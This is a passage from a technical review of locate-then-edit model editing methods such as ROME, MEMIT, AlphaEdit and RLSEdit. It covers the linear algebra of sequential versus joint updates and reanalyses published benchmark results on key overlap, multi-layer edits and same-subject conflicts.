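with AlphaEdit's own matrix in place of MEMIT's A_t. They define r_t as v_t − W0 k_t. Compared with the recursion, the rule then lacks the correction −Δ_(t−1) k_t, so it writes the whole residual even where earlier edits have already supplied part of it.

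Wang and colleagues describe AlphaEdit differently. They say the new step has to fit the value starting from the current weights, so v_t − W_(t−1) k_t replaces r_t and already includes the correction. If AlphaEdit's program works this way, it is batch-equivalent for its own objective, at least with fixed keys and values. This is because the old part of the objective is a quadratic function with its minimum at Δ_(t−1), so penalising a step's size and its effect on the stored keys is the same as penalising the loss of fit to all the old facts.

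The same ambiguity affects methods that keep no record of past keys. The "history-agnostic" MEMIT rule of Liu and colleagues, read literally, measures r_t from W0, which makes it the sum of separate single-fact MEMIT edits. If r_t is instead measured from the current weights, the rule is sequential editing.

### How fast the weights can grow

Liu and colleagues prove upper bounds on the norm of the edited matrix after t edits. The bound grows linearly with t for history-agnostic editing, grows logarithmically for history-regularised editing, and stays constant for the batch-equivalent update. The actual norm may be much smaller than these bounds.

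They use a one-dimensional example, in which the same request arrives repeatedly, to show that such growth can occur. Suppose the key is 1, λC is 1 and the request needs a change of r. The table gives the total change after 100 repetitions. The first column follows their example, and the second applies the same rules but measures the residual from the current weights.

| Editor | Residual from W0 | Residual from current weights |
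| --- | --- | --- |
| Without past keys | 50 r | r |
| With past keys | 4.2 r | 0.99 r |

The lower right entry is the batch-equivalent update. Both large entries come from rewriting a fact that the matrix already holds. When residuals are measured from the current weights and the targets stay fixed, the projection argument used for ROME also applies to sequential MEMIT. The norm of the total change then grows at most in proportion to √t, even without a record of past keys. Linear growth therefore requires targets that keep moving away as the weights change. This can happen in a real model, where the editor searches for each new value with the edited weights in place.

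The logarithmic and constant bounds assume that the edited keys eventually cover every direction of key space about evenly, which requires at least d_k keys. In Llama-3-8B, d_k is 14,336 and the experiments made only 10,000 edits, so the bounds describe a later stage than the experiments reached. The weights were still growing slowly under the batch-equivalent update. In Qwen3-8B, the first edited layer's norm rose from 170 after 1,000 CounterFact edits to 212 after 10,000, and the next layer's norm rose from 177 to 189.

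### Ten thousand edits

Wang and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100 and then scored the full set of edits. The figures are averages over three random seeds.

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | RLSEdit | 89.94 | 72.84 | 60.56 |
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 66.78 | 58.27 | 51.79 |
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 49.73 | 49.24 | 51.54 |
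| Llama-3-8B | ROME | 47.57 | 48.45 | 52.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLSEdit | 94.45 | 68.55 | 73.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaEdit | 94.10 | 70.29 | 75.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MEMIT | 53.13 | 51.39 | 51.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ROME | 35.70 | 37.16 | 65.20 |

MEMIT ends near 50, the chance level, on all three scores for both models. Storing past keys makes a large difference on both models. RLSEdit and AlphaEdit both store them, and their scores are far apart on Llama-3-8B but almost the same on Qwen2.5-7B. The Qwen2.5-7B result would be expected if the two methods shared a recursion and differed only in their regularisers. On zsRE with Llama-3-8B, efficacy was 81.20 for RLSEdit, 70.04 for AlphaEdit, 1.52 for ROME and 0.96 for MEMIT.

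They also report that, after all 10,000 edits on Llama-3-8B, efficacy was 71.22 on the first 500 facts and 81.28 on the first 4,000, compared with 89.94 overall. The order of edits makes no difference in exact recursive least squares, so early facts should do as well as late ones. Something other than the recursion must have weakened them. The most likely cause is that the edited model no longer produces the keys that the editor stored for those facts.

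Liu and colleagues ran a harsher test, making 10,000 CounterFact edits one at a time in layers 4 to 8 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each layer had its own objective, and the batch-equivalent update took all its keys and residuals from the original model. An edit counted as successful only if the new object was the model's top prediction. Editors that did not use keys from earlier edits failed within a few hundred edits, and sequential AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000. After all 10,000, the batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit still succeeded on 92.5 percent of edits, and on 71.4 percent of rephrased prompts. It scored 20.8 on unrelated facts, compared with 21.6 for the unedited model.

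In the same study, success with MEMIT's batch-equivalent version on this model fell only from 99.3 percent after 300 edits to 96.4 percent after 6,000. Over the same range, success fell from 99.3 to 64.6 percent with HSE, a method that uses past keys when it searches for each new residual, and from 79.7 percent to zero with PMET, a variant of MEMIT made for batches.

These comparisons may change two things at once, because the batch-equivalent update includes the correction term and also takes its keys and residuals from the original model. Liu and colleagues don't state which residual the baseline runs used. But they explain the explosive weight growth just before collapse by noting that keys and residuals can grow with the edited weights, which suggests that the baselines took both from the edited model. If AlphaEdit already has the correction term, most of its failure would have to come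 from where it takes its keys and values.

### Rounding errors

The recursion gives the joint solution only in exact arithmetic. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of computing it on Qwen3-8B in 32-bit precision, using the batch solution as the reference. The table gives the success rates.

| Computation | CounterFact, 2,000 edits | CounterFact, 10,000 edits | zsRE, 10,000 edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
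| One joint batch | 97.6 | 91.3 | 90.9 |
| Inverse and weights both updated recursively | 95.3 | 81.2 | 83.9 |
| New inverse each time, weights updated recursively | 96.9 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| A_t and B_t stored, weights recomputed from W0 | 97.6 | 91.3 | 90.9 |

The last method matches the batch because it solves the batch formula again after every edit. The fully recursive method loses ten points on CounterFact but is faster. On Llama-3-8B it took 9 hours for 10,000 edits, compared with 15 to 18 hours for sequential MEMIT, EMMET and AlphaEdit. Finding the keys and values took about 8 hours of each run. Larger batches should reduce the rounding problem because they require fewer recursive steps. RLSEdit needed 100 steps for its 10,000 edits, compared with 10,000 if the edits were made one at a time.

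The equivalence also fails when MEMIT spreads an edit over several layers, as it usually does, because the keys no longer stay fixed. In this setting, one batch of 10,000 CounterFact edits on Qwen3-8B reached 92.1 percent success. Sequential editing reached 89.7 percent when the target values were computed from the original model and 93.8 percent when they were computed from the current one. On zsRE the figures, in the same order, were 91.3, 88.8 and 98.3 percent. Sequential editing can therefore beat the batch when each new target is computed from the already edited model, an advantage the algebra can't represent because it assumes fixed target values.

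### MEMIT against sequential ROME in 2022

An older result seems to show a much larger benefit from solving for edits jointly. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues made 10,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J, once with MEMIT, which solves for all of them together, and once with ROME, which makes them one by one.

| Model | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited GPT-J | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
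| Sequential ROME | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 |

Specificity here is accuracy on a random unrelated fact, so ROME's edits had destroyed nearly all the unrelated knowledge the test measured. On CounterFact, ROME did well up to 10 edits and began to degrade at 32. By 10,000 edits, its efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores were all about 50, while MEMIT scored 98.9, 88.6 and 73.7.

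The two methods differed in much more than the joint solve. ROME edited only layer 5, while MEMIT spread its changes over layers 3 to 8, and in an ablation in the same paper, editing more layers improved all three kinds of score. ROME enforced each new value exactly, while MEMIT used least squares with λ = 15,000 and capped the size of the requested change. MEMIT also found all its target values on the unedited model, whereas ROME found each one on a model that thousands of earlier edits might already have damaged.

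In the linear model with fixed keys and values, sequential ROME does little damage to the preserved keys. Under the random-key model, an exact joint solution for 10,000 facts in GPT-J would do more than three times as much damage. A specificity of 0.9 therefore suggests causes outside the linear model, such as the flaw in ROME's original implementation or keys that change during editing.

The later experiments make a better comparison because Wang and colleagues ran MEMIT itself as a sequence. It still collapsed, so least squares alone doesn't protect a model during a long run of edits. But their models and batch size differ from those used in 2022, so we can't use their result to work out how much each cause contributed to the original gap.

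### When one large batch does worse

In *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They used MEMIT and EMMET to make 4,096 edits in layer 1 of Llama-3-8B (counting layers from zero), either all at once or as a sequence of smaller batches. The single batch had the worst efficacy and paraphrase scores, although larger batches had better neighbourhood scores. They considered batches of 1,024 the best compromise and argued that research should combine batches with sequences instead of aiming for ever larger batches.

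The algebra can explain this pattern for MEMIT. The joint solution is optimal only for its own objective, with a particular λ. A sequence of edits that leaves out past keys applies the preservation penalty to each step separately, so the total change can be larger. Suppose two whitened keys have length 1 and an overlap of 0.5, both facts need the same residual, and λ = 1. The joint update writes 60 percent of the residual at each key and does damage of 0.48 ‖r‖². Two successive MEMIT edits write 69 percent at the first key and 62.5 percent at the second, and do damage of 0.58 ‖r‖². In this example, splitting the batch acts like lowering λ, which strengthens the edits but also increases their effect on everything else. Yoon and colleagues saw the same trade-off in their scores.

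They also tuned λ on batches of 1,024, the size that later performed best. A fair test would tune it for each size. Their report of the tuning is unreliable too. The text gives the chosen λ as 5 × 10^(-4), but the results table lists 5 × 10^4. The table's rows for λ = 1 and λ = 10 are probably copying errors, because they exactly repeat the paper's single-edit scores for MEMIT and ROME. Among the remaining rows, 5 × 10^4 has the best combined score, at 86.49.

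EMMET did worse with a single large batch than with a sequence of smaller ones, which is harder to explain. Yoon and colleagues set its constant, presumably the added diagonal, to zero, so the constraints should have been exact. An exact joint solution returns every target value at its key, and splitting the batch can only disturb the earlier facts. Yet efficacy had already fallen to 94.09 in the tuning run with 1,024 edits. Numerical errors in inverting G could be responsible. The exact update might also have been so large that it disrupted the model's processing even with the right outputs at the stored keys. The neighbourhood score in that tuning run was 53.5, close to chance, which supports the second explanation.

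The findings of 2024 and 2026 don't conflict, because the studies compared different things. With four batches of 1,024 edits, later batches can disturb earlier ones only three times, while with 10,000 single edits this can happen thousands of times. Yoon and colleagues edited one layer and counted an edit as successful if the new object was more probable than the old one. Liu and colleagues edited five layers and required the new object to be the top prediction. Neither method in the 2024 study stored past keys, so that study didn't test the recursion.

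A direct test would repeat the 2024 experiment with MEMIT in four batches of 1,024 edits. It would add each batch's keys to A and compute all keys and values from the original model. The result should match the single batch of 4,096 up to rounding. If the sequence did better only when the editor recomputed keys and values between batches, the advantage would come from recomputing them, not from using smaller batches.

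## Where a real transformer departs from the linear model

The algebra takes the target values, the keys and C as given, and it covers only one matrix. In a real model, an editor has to search for the values, the keys depend on the text and on earlier layers, and C is an estimate. Each of these can cause errors that a joint solution doesn't remove.

### Target values found one at a time

MEMIT computes the weight update jointly, but only after finding a target hidden state for each fact separately. For each fact, Meng and colleagues run gradient descent on the unedited model to find a hidden state that makes the new object likely. Each run is independent of the other edits, so the runs could be done in parallel. They did them in series, which took 6.5 of the 7.4 hours needed for 10,000 edits to GPT-J.

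Edits optimised separately can fail when they affect the same prompt. Suppose one edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, another moves the Colosseum to Madrid, and a prompt mentions both before asking where one of them stands. Even if the joint solution produces both target values exactly, the answer may be wrong, because later layers read both changed states, while the editor optimised each one with the other building unchanged. A better weight update can't fix this, because the error doesn't come from crosstalk in the matrix. Each CounterFact prompt asks about only one subject, so the benchmark's scores would rarely show the problem.

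Several facts about one subject are an extreme case, because they share a key as well as a prompt. In *MEMIT-Merge*, Dong, Shen and Xia (2025) built a set of 100 false facts about "John Smith" and a second set with the same relations and objects but a different subject for each fact. Batch size had almost no effect on MEMIT's success when the subjects differed, but with one subject, success dropped sharply at a batch size of 2 and was below 50 percent at 10. Plain fine-tuning did about equally well on both sets, so the John Smith facts don't seem to be inherently harder.

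The linear model predicts this failure. When many facts share a key, MEMIT's output at that key is close to the mean of their residuals. If 100 residuals are equally long and perpendicular, their mean is a tenth as long as each of them and includes 1 percent of each fact's residual.

MEMIT-Merge changes only the search for values. It looks for one value per subject that makes each of the subject's new objects likely after its own prompt. The table shows the percentage of successful edits in batches of 100.

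| Model | MEMIT, different subjects | MEMIT, one subject | MEMIT-Merge, one subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 30 | 55 |
| GPT-J | 100 | 27 | 51 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99 | 38 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99 | 31 | 67 |

Dong and colleagues also report success above 90 percent where MEMIT falls to about 50 percent, though this must refer to smaller batches. The improvement is still large, and it comes from choosing the values together, since both methods use the same formula for the weights.

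### Spreading an edit over several layers

MEMIT usually edits a range of layers, which in GPT-J runs from layer 3 to layer 8. Let L be the last layer in the range, h_i the current hidden state there for fact i, and z_i the state that the search found. MEMIT goes through the layers in ascending order and does the following at each layer l:

1. It runs the model with all the changes made so far and records the keys at layer l and the states h_i.
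2. It sets each residual to (z_i − h_i)/(L − l + 1), so layer 3 of GPT-J has to supply a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and layer 8 everything that is left.
3. It solves for the joint update at layer l and adds it to the weights.

Measuring the gap again at each layer partly makes up for the shrinkage that λ causes. By the earlier estimate, a typical GPT-J key receives 52 percent of the residual requested at one layer when λ = 15,000. If every layer writes a share s of its request, and the layers in between pass the change on unaltered, the part still missing after six layers is

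(1 − s/6)(1 − s/5)(1 − s/4)(1 − s/3)(1 − s/2)(1 − s).

For s = 0.52 this is 0.21, so the edit produces 79 percent of the intended change instead of 52 percent. Both figures are estimates for typical keys from ordinary text, not for the keys of edited subjects.

Results for single edits on Llama-2-7B are consistent with this. In the single-layer tests by Gupta and colleagues, MEMIT's paraphrase magnitude was about 11 points below ROME's. When they spread the edits over five layers, the gap shrank to about 1 point, with MEMIT at 72.2 and ROME at 73.3.

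Spreading edits over several layers improved the scores on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but not on Llama-2-7B, for batches larger than MEMIT could handle in a single layer in Gupta and colleagues' 2024 experiments. They took their settings from earlier work without tuning them for each batch size, so the single-layer limits apply to those configurations and don't measure the capacity of a layer.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, argue that dividing one residual among the layers makes edits less accurate. They replaced the MLP output at a single layer with the value MEMIT would aim for there and measured how much the new object's probability rose. In three models, the rise was close to 1 at the last layer of the range and below 0.1 at the first. When they optimised a residual directly for each layer, the rise was nearly 1 at every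 layer. But in this test the division rule gives the last layer the whole residual and the first layer only a fifth or a sixth of it, so some of the decline must come from the smaller change at earlier layers rather than their distance from the last layer.

Their theoretical argument has a similar weakness. They bound the error in the weight update by an expression containing (L − l)‖R‖, where R holds the residuals at the last layer. The same triangle inequality gives the smaller factor (L − l)/(L − l + 1), which never exceeds 1, so the division alone doesn't make the bound grow steadily with distance. Any such growth must come from the other term, the difference between the last layer's residual and the best residual for layer l, which they found to be larger for more distant layers.

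The editing results are better evidence. Li and colleagues changed four existing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, to edit only the first and last layers of the range and optimise a separate residual for each. Performance rose by an average of 35.59 percent in twelve experiments with sequential batches. This suggests that a good residual for one layer isn't a scaled copy of the residual for another.

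### Why multi-layer updates don't simply add

When only one layer is edited, the keys for a given text can't change, because the input to W0 comes from earlier layers and from attention in the same layer, none of which depend on W0. Sequential ROME on GPT-J edited only layer 5, so changing keys can't explain its collapse in 2022.

With several edited layers, adding separately computed updates can fail even if all the keys are perpendicular in whitened space at every layer of the unedited model. Suppose two edits both move a building to Paris, and their whitened keys at layer 4 are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Layer 3 has no crosstalk, but both edits write something similar there, each adding 0.5 to the third entry of its own layer-4 key. The separately computed updates at layer 4 therefore use (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5). These keys have an overlap coefficient of 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, so when the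 updates are added, a fifth of each edit's residual at layer 4 appears at the other's key. The states that reach layer 5 then differ from those either edit was computed for, and the error can grow in later layers.

Joint MEMIT handles this case better. After changing layer 3, it records both shifted keys and solves for them together at layer 4. Any remaining error is added to the gap for the next layer. The size of the problem in practice is uncertain. In Sugawara and Okada's test with AlphaEdit, shifting keys seemed to lower edit success by only about 2 points, but they merged ten large blocks, each of which already accounted for the shifts caused by its own 500 edits.

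### Average keys and actual keys

Even in a single layer, the key an editor uses isn't quite the key that a prompt produces. Let k̄ be the average over random prefixes and k the key for a particular prompt. By the single-edit formula, an exact edit adds the residual r multiplied by

p = k̄^T C^(-1) k / (k̄^T C^(-1) k̄).

The mean of p is exactly 1 over the prefixes averaged into k̄, but individual prompts receive more or less than the full residual. Crosstalk from other edits also varies from prompt to prompt. Keys from actual prompts can overlap even when the two edits' average keys are perpendicular.

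Gupta and colleagues think this mismatch is why exact constraints bring no benefit. The linear model supports their explanation only if context moves keys along the directions that separate similar subjects. In the earlier example of two facts with an overlap of 0.95 and perpendicular residuals, the exact joint update magnifies any offset along the difference between the two keys about 4.5 times. An offset of length 0.2 in that direction therefore causes an error of 0.89, almost as large as the crosstalk of 0.95 that the joint solution removed. But an offset as long as the key itself, in a random direction among GPT-J's 16,384 dimensions, typically causes an error of only about 0.04. Measuring the keys of edited subjects under many prefixes would show whether context moves them along the separating directions.

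### Two different keys in ROME's code

The original ROME program mixed the two kinds of key. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that instead of the published formula it computed

Δ = (v − W0 k_o) k̄^T C^(-1) / (k̄^T C^(-1) k_o),

where k_o is the key from the bare prompt, without a prefix. Multiplying by k_o shows that this update gives exactly v on the bare prompt. But it isn't the least damaging update that does so, unless k̄ and k_o point the same way in whitened space. If the angle between them there is θ, substitution shows that the damage to the preserved keys is 1/cos²θ times the minimum. That factor is 1.33 at 30 degrees and about 3,300 at 89 degrees.

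For a few facts, the two keys are almost perpendicular, and a single edit then ruins the model. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, compared such facts with 1,000 ordinary ones. On GPT-J, the denominator averaged 0.04 for the damaging edits and 12.78 for the others. The worst of these edits raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 49 to about 25,900. Using the average key throughout kept perplexity below 52.

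In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all of these facts have a one-token subject at the start of the prompt. The first token can attend only to itself, and its internal states are quite different from those of later tokens. Adding a prefix moves the subject away from the first position, so k̄ is a normal key and k_o is not. Llama-2-7B avoids this because its tokenizer puts a special token first, but it collapsed on 21 other CounterFact facts whose subjects end in a full stop.

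Consistent use of k̄ prevents the collapse, but these edits still mostly fail on the bare prompt. The near-zero product k̄^T C^(-1) k_o moves from the denominator of the update to the numerator of p, so the update adds almost none of the residual there. Yang and colleagues measured an efficacy of 5 percent on GPT-2 XL and 31 percent on GPT-J for these facts. Putting a random prefix before the test prompts raised it to 100 percent on both models.

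The flaw matters much more when edits accumulate in one model. The table shows results on GPT-J for 5,000 CounterFact facts, either with each fact edited into a fresh copy of the model or with all of them edited into one copy in sequence. r-ROME uses the average key everywhere, while p-ROME uses the bare key.

| Version | Setting | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
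| Original | fresh model | 99.9 | 96.3 | 75.8 |
| r-ROME | fresh model | 99.7 | 99.1 | 80.6 |
| p-ROME | fresh model | 99.9 | 97.0 | 80.0 |
| Original | sequence | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 |
| r-ROME | sequence | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 |
| p-ROME | sequence | 99.9 | 94.1 | 52.6 |

Averaging results over edits made to fresh models hides a rare disastrous edit, but when edits are made in sequence, one such edit affects every fact. The same would happen in a sum of separate edits, because crosstalk from an abnormally large update reaches all the other keys. This flaw in ROME probably contributed a good deal to its poor results against MEMIT in 2022, but it wasn't the only problem, since r-ROME's neighbourhood score still fell by 21 points.

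### An estimated C

The last fixed quantity is C, which editors usually estimate from a very large sample. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* tested how much of that sample they need. The table gives combined CounterFact scores for edits spread over several layers, with the sample size expressed as a multiple of d_k.

| Model and method | Batch size | d_k | 2 d_k | 10 d_k | 44 million |
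| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J, EMMET | 1 | 50.5 | 87.7 | 89.5 | 89.7 |
| GPT-J, EMMET | 1,024 | 73.5 | 85.5 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 1,024 | 65.0 | 88.2 | 88.9 | 88.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, MEMIT | 1 | 53.4 | 65.0 | 83.8 | 79.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, MEMIT | 256 | 63.0 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 77.6 |

The minimum of d_k keys gives poor results. Twice that number is nearly enough for GPT-J. Llama-2-7B needs more, apparently because its sampled keys are highly correlated. The paper recommends 10 d_k, which is less than 0.4 percent of the original sample.

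Random matrix theory explains why d_k keys, the minimum for an invertible estimate of C, aren't enough. If the keys were independent Gaussian vectors, an estimate from d_k of them would have some eigenvalues very close to zero, so its inverse would be very large in random directions. With N samples, the inverse is on average about N/(N − d_k) times too large, which is a factor of 2 at 2 d_k and 1.11 at 10 d_k. A constant factor like this cancels in ROME's formula. In MEMIT, when C is an average, doubling C^(-1) has the same effect as halving λ, so a small sample should strengthen the edits and do more harm to neighbouring facts. On GPT-2 XL, in batches of 1,024, cutting the sample from 44 million keys to 2 d_k did raise MEMIT's efficacy from 95.5 to 99.4 and lower its neighbourhood score from 70.4 to 67.6.

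A sample that is large enough for editing may still be too small for measuring overlaps. Under the same Gaussian assumption, sampling adds an error of about 1/√(N − d_k) to each overlap coefficient. In GPT-J, with N = 2 d_k samples, the error is about 1/128, as large as the typical overlap between two random keys. With 44 million independent samples, the error would be about 1/6,600.

### Controls for a fair comparison

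An experiment that compares the sum of separate edits with a joint solution should differ only in the matrix between R and K^T C^(-1). That requires the following controls:

- **One edited layer.** The keys then stay fixed, and neither method gets a chance to correct its errors in a later layer.
- **The same keys.** Both methods should use the same prefixes and the average key throughout, as r-ROME does. The batch should contain only one fact per subject.
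- **The same values.** The experimenter should find every value on the unedited model, store it, and use it for both updates.
- **The same C and the same λ.** Summed ROME edits belong with EMMET without its added diagonal, and summed single-fact MEMIT edits with joint MEMIT at equal λ.
- **Outputs as well as scores.** Comparing W k with v at each edited key, and again at the keys from actual prompts, would separate crosstalk from the mismatch between average and actual keys.

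## What key overlap shows about how facts are stored

The sum of separate edits differs from the joint solution only when edited keys overlap. Hu and colleagues consider this overlap the fundamental reason why models fail after many edits. Their measurements are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they first seem, and also weaker evidence that facts with overlapping keys share storage.

### Overlaps among 128 subjects

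Hu and colleagues randomly selected 128 CounterFact facts that all their models complete correctly. In each layer, they recorded the key at the last token of every subject and computed the overlap coefficient p_ij, the share of edit i's residual that appears at key j. This gives 16,256 coefficients per layer, excluding the diagonal. The models range in size from GPT2-Small to Llama-2-13B and include Llama-3.1-8B.

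The sharp peak at zero and the heavy tails appear in every layer of every model. Kurtosis is 3 for a Gaussian distribution and higher for one with a sharper peak and heavier tails. It tends to rise with model size within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, and it is higher in early layers than in late ones. Hu and colleagues interpret higher kurtosis as weaker overlap and infer that larger models store facts in more nearly orthogonal directions.

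Individual pairs are listed only for layer 0, the first layer. For each pair, the table gives the coefficient from the first subject to the second, then from the second to the first.

| Subjects | GPT2-Small | GPT2-Large | GPT-J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vladimir Mayakovsky, Vladimir Bukovsky | 0.98, 0.87 | 0.94, 0.95 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Pierre Trabaud, Patrick Rambaud | 0.90, 0.97 | 0.97, 0.96 | 1.00, 1.00 |
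| Mac OS X 10.1, Windows 8.1 | 0.94, 0.82 | 0.87, 0.71 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Ilya Nikolaevich Ulyanov, Nikolay Nekrasov | 0.74, 0.73 | 0.90, 0.83 | 1.00, 1.00 |

Hu and colleagues attribute these overlaps to shared meaning. For example, Mayakovsky and Bukovsky both spoke Russian, and the researchers predict that editing this layer to change Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's.

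Spelling seems a better explanation. In GPT-J, seven pairs have a coefficient of 1.00 in both directions, and the names in each pair end in the same letters. The other three pairs are Croatia and the Independent State of Croatia, Afghanistan and the Kingdom of Afghanistan, and the University of Washington paired with itself in two prompts.

In layer 0 of GPT-J, two subjects that end in the same token have a coefficient of exactly 1, whatever their names mean, because the key depends only on the last token. GPT-2 runs attention before the MLP, but GPT-J feeds both the same input, so attention in layer 0 can't affect that layer's MLP. GPT-J also adds no position vector to its token embeddings.

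The next coefficient on GPT-J's list is 0.13, for Windows 2000 and the Honda S2000, followed by 0.12 for Final Fantasy X and the Honda CBX. The architecture alone would produce the drop from 1.00 to 0.13, though Hu and colleagues take it as a sign that larger models make finer distinctions.

Editing methods don't usually change layer 0. In GPT-J, for example, MEMIT starts at layer 3. By then, attention has brought in the earlier tokens of the name, so the two Vladimirs may have quite different keys. Hu and colleagues report overlapping pairs in later layers too, but without a list of those pairs we can't tell whether spelling still explains the overlap.

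### What whitening does by itself

The peak at zero follows largely from the definition of the coefficient. Let C be the average of x x^T over ordinary keys x, and let g = k^T C^(-1) k for an edited key k. The average squared overlap between k and the ordinary keys is then

k^T C^(-1) C C^(-1) k / g² = 1/g.

This derivation requires only that C is invertible, so the result would also hold for an untrained model. Since g averages d_k over ordinary keys, a typical overlap is about 1/√d_k, which is 0.018 in GPT2-Small, whose keys have 3,072 entries, and 0.008 in GPT-J. A wider model therefore has a narrower peak even if training does nothing to separate its facts.

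Kurtosis can rise for the same reason. Suppose that 14 of the 16,256 coefficients equal 1, as in layer 0 of GPT-J, and that the rest are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1/√d_k. The kurtosis is then about 610 with GPT2-Small's key dimension and about 1,010 with GPT-J's. Replacing the 14 large coefficients with draws from the same Gaussian would lower it to 3. Hu and colleagues would interpret this drop as stronger overlap, although the overlaps would have become smaller.

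The informative coefficients are therefore the ones furthest from zero. The largest of 16,256 random coefficients would be about four standard deviations from zero, or 0.03 in GPT-J. An overlap of 0.13 between Windows 2000 and the Honda S2000 is far too large to be chance, but it probably reflects the "2000" in both names rather than any information the model stores about software or cars.

The identity covers ordinary keys, but edited keys come from the last tokens of subjects and may share directions that C doesn't suppress. Park and colleagues built their editor, SUIT, on this idea. They collected the keys of 10,000 entities, found the directions with the largest singular values, and removed those directions from each edited key, assuming that all entities share them. With a matching restriction on the residual, SUIT preserved unedited facts much better than AlphaEdit did. But they didn't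 subtract the mean key first, so the removed directions may include some along which entities differ strongly. The improvement therefore doesn't prove that the removed part was common to all subjects.

*Beyond the Covariance Trap* makes the stronger claim that editors don't need C because subject keys are already orthogonal. It bases this on an average ordinary cosine of only 0.04 between different subjects in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the last layers of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, however, Hu and colleagues found that the angles clustered around 90 degrees only after whitening. Both results may be right, since they come from different models and possibly different depths.

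Even so, an average of 0.04 can produce a large error in a large batch. Suppose an editor replaces C with the identity matrix, computes 1,000 edits separately and adds them. If every pair of residuals has a cosine of 0.25, the earlier formula for a nonzero mean overlap gives an error about 20 times as long as the intended residual.

### Several facts about one subject

Facts about one subject usually have nearly the same key because, in this kind of language model, the state at a token can't depend on later tokens. In "John Smith's doctoral advisor is", the relation comes after the subject, so the key at "Smith" would be identical if the prompt were about his employer.

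Dong and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the average distance between keys in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using ordinary coordinates.

| Prompt | One subject | Different subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "{subject}'s {relation} is" | 0.0 | 25.8 |
| "The name of the {relation} of {subject} is" | 10.5 | 26.2 |

When the relation comes before the subject, attention can carry it into the key, and the distance between keys for the same subject rises to about 40 percent of that between keys for different subjects. In batches with average distances of about 0, 10 and 25, MEMIT's success fell as the keys got closer together. This experiment is more informative than comparing only identical and different keys, because the middle group contains facts about one subject whose keys still differ.

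MEMIT also preserved more unrelated knowledge when its same-subject edits failed. On GPT-J, its specificity was 100 percent for 100 facts about John Smith and 93 percent for facts about different subjects. Dong and colleagues attribute the higher figure to the low success rate of the same-subject edits. The high specificity and the low success rate would both follow if MEMIT writes only the mean of the conflicting residuals, which is short.

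CounterFact rarely tests edits to several facts about the same subject, since its 20,391 subjects have an average of only 1.1 facts each. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces S2RKE, a benchmark of 22,064 records about 4,503 subjects. Each subject has 3 to 13 facts, with an average of 4.9.

They tested six editors on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B, repeating each test 30 times with different facts. ROME, MEMIT and PMET scored much lower when all the facts in a run shared a subject than when every fact had a different one. The other three editors (fine-tuning, MEND and a method that edits individual neurons) showed little difference, but their scores were lower in general and so had less room to fall.

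Duan and colleagues also found that the first edit in a sequence scored much lower when the last edit was about the same subject than when it was about a different one. When they made two MEMIT edits to GPT-J about the same subject, the cosine between the keys was close to 1, and success on the first fact was again much lower. The linear model predicts both results because the edits share a key. They attribute the results to an "over-reliance on subject information", which is accurate if the phrase refers to the token at which these methods take the key.

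MEMIT-Merge avoids this conflict by finding one value per subject, but the merged edit may be fragile. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* finds that the gradients for two relations of one subject are nearly perpendicular, with average cosines of 0.04 to 0.08. To measure fragility, it adds random noise to the optimised value and records how long the noise vector can be before accuracy drops below a threshold such as 90 percent. This maximum length averaged 92.9 for single facts and 23.3 for merged ones.

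Rewording the prompt as a question or an instruction also changes the key. The cosine with the original key stayed between 0.88 and 0.92, but the update's output moved by 26.1 on average, which is above the merged value's limit of 23.3. This comparison is only suggestive, because the limit comes from noise in random directions, while a change of key moves the output in particular directions. Replacing C with the identity matrix reduced the movement to 17.4. This suggests that whitening often separates different subjects but can also separate two phrasings about the same subject.

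*SetKE* (2025) looks for shared storage more directly. It uses an attribution method to find the neurons that contribute most to each fact, and reports that GPT-2 uses many of the same neurons for facts with common elements. It illustrates this with one example of three facts. Prompts that share a subject also share tokens, so some overlap in neurons is likely even if the facts are stored separately.

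The same-subject results could all occur even if the model had not learned the facts together. A transformer with random weights would also give identical keys to "John Smith's employer is" and "John Smith's doctoral advisor is".

### One fact in several languages

Comparing languages is useful because a fact's content stays the same while the words change. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) computed the overlap coefficient from a fact's English key to its key in each of four other languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the coefficient for German peaked at about 0.4 near layer 12, while those for Hindi and Urdu stayed below 0.08 in every layer.

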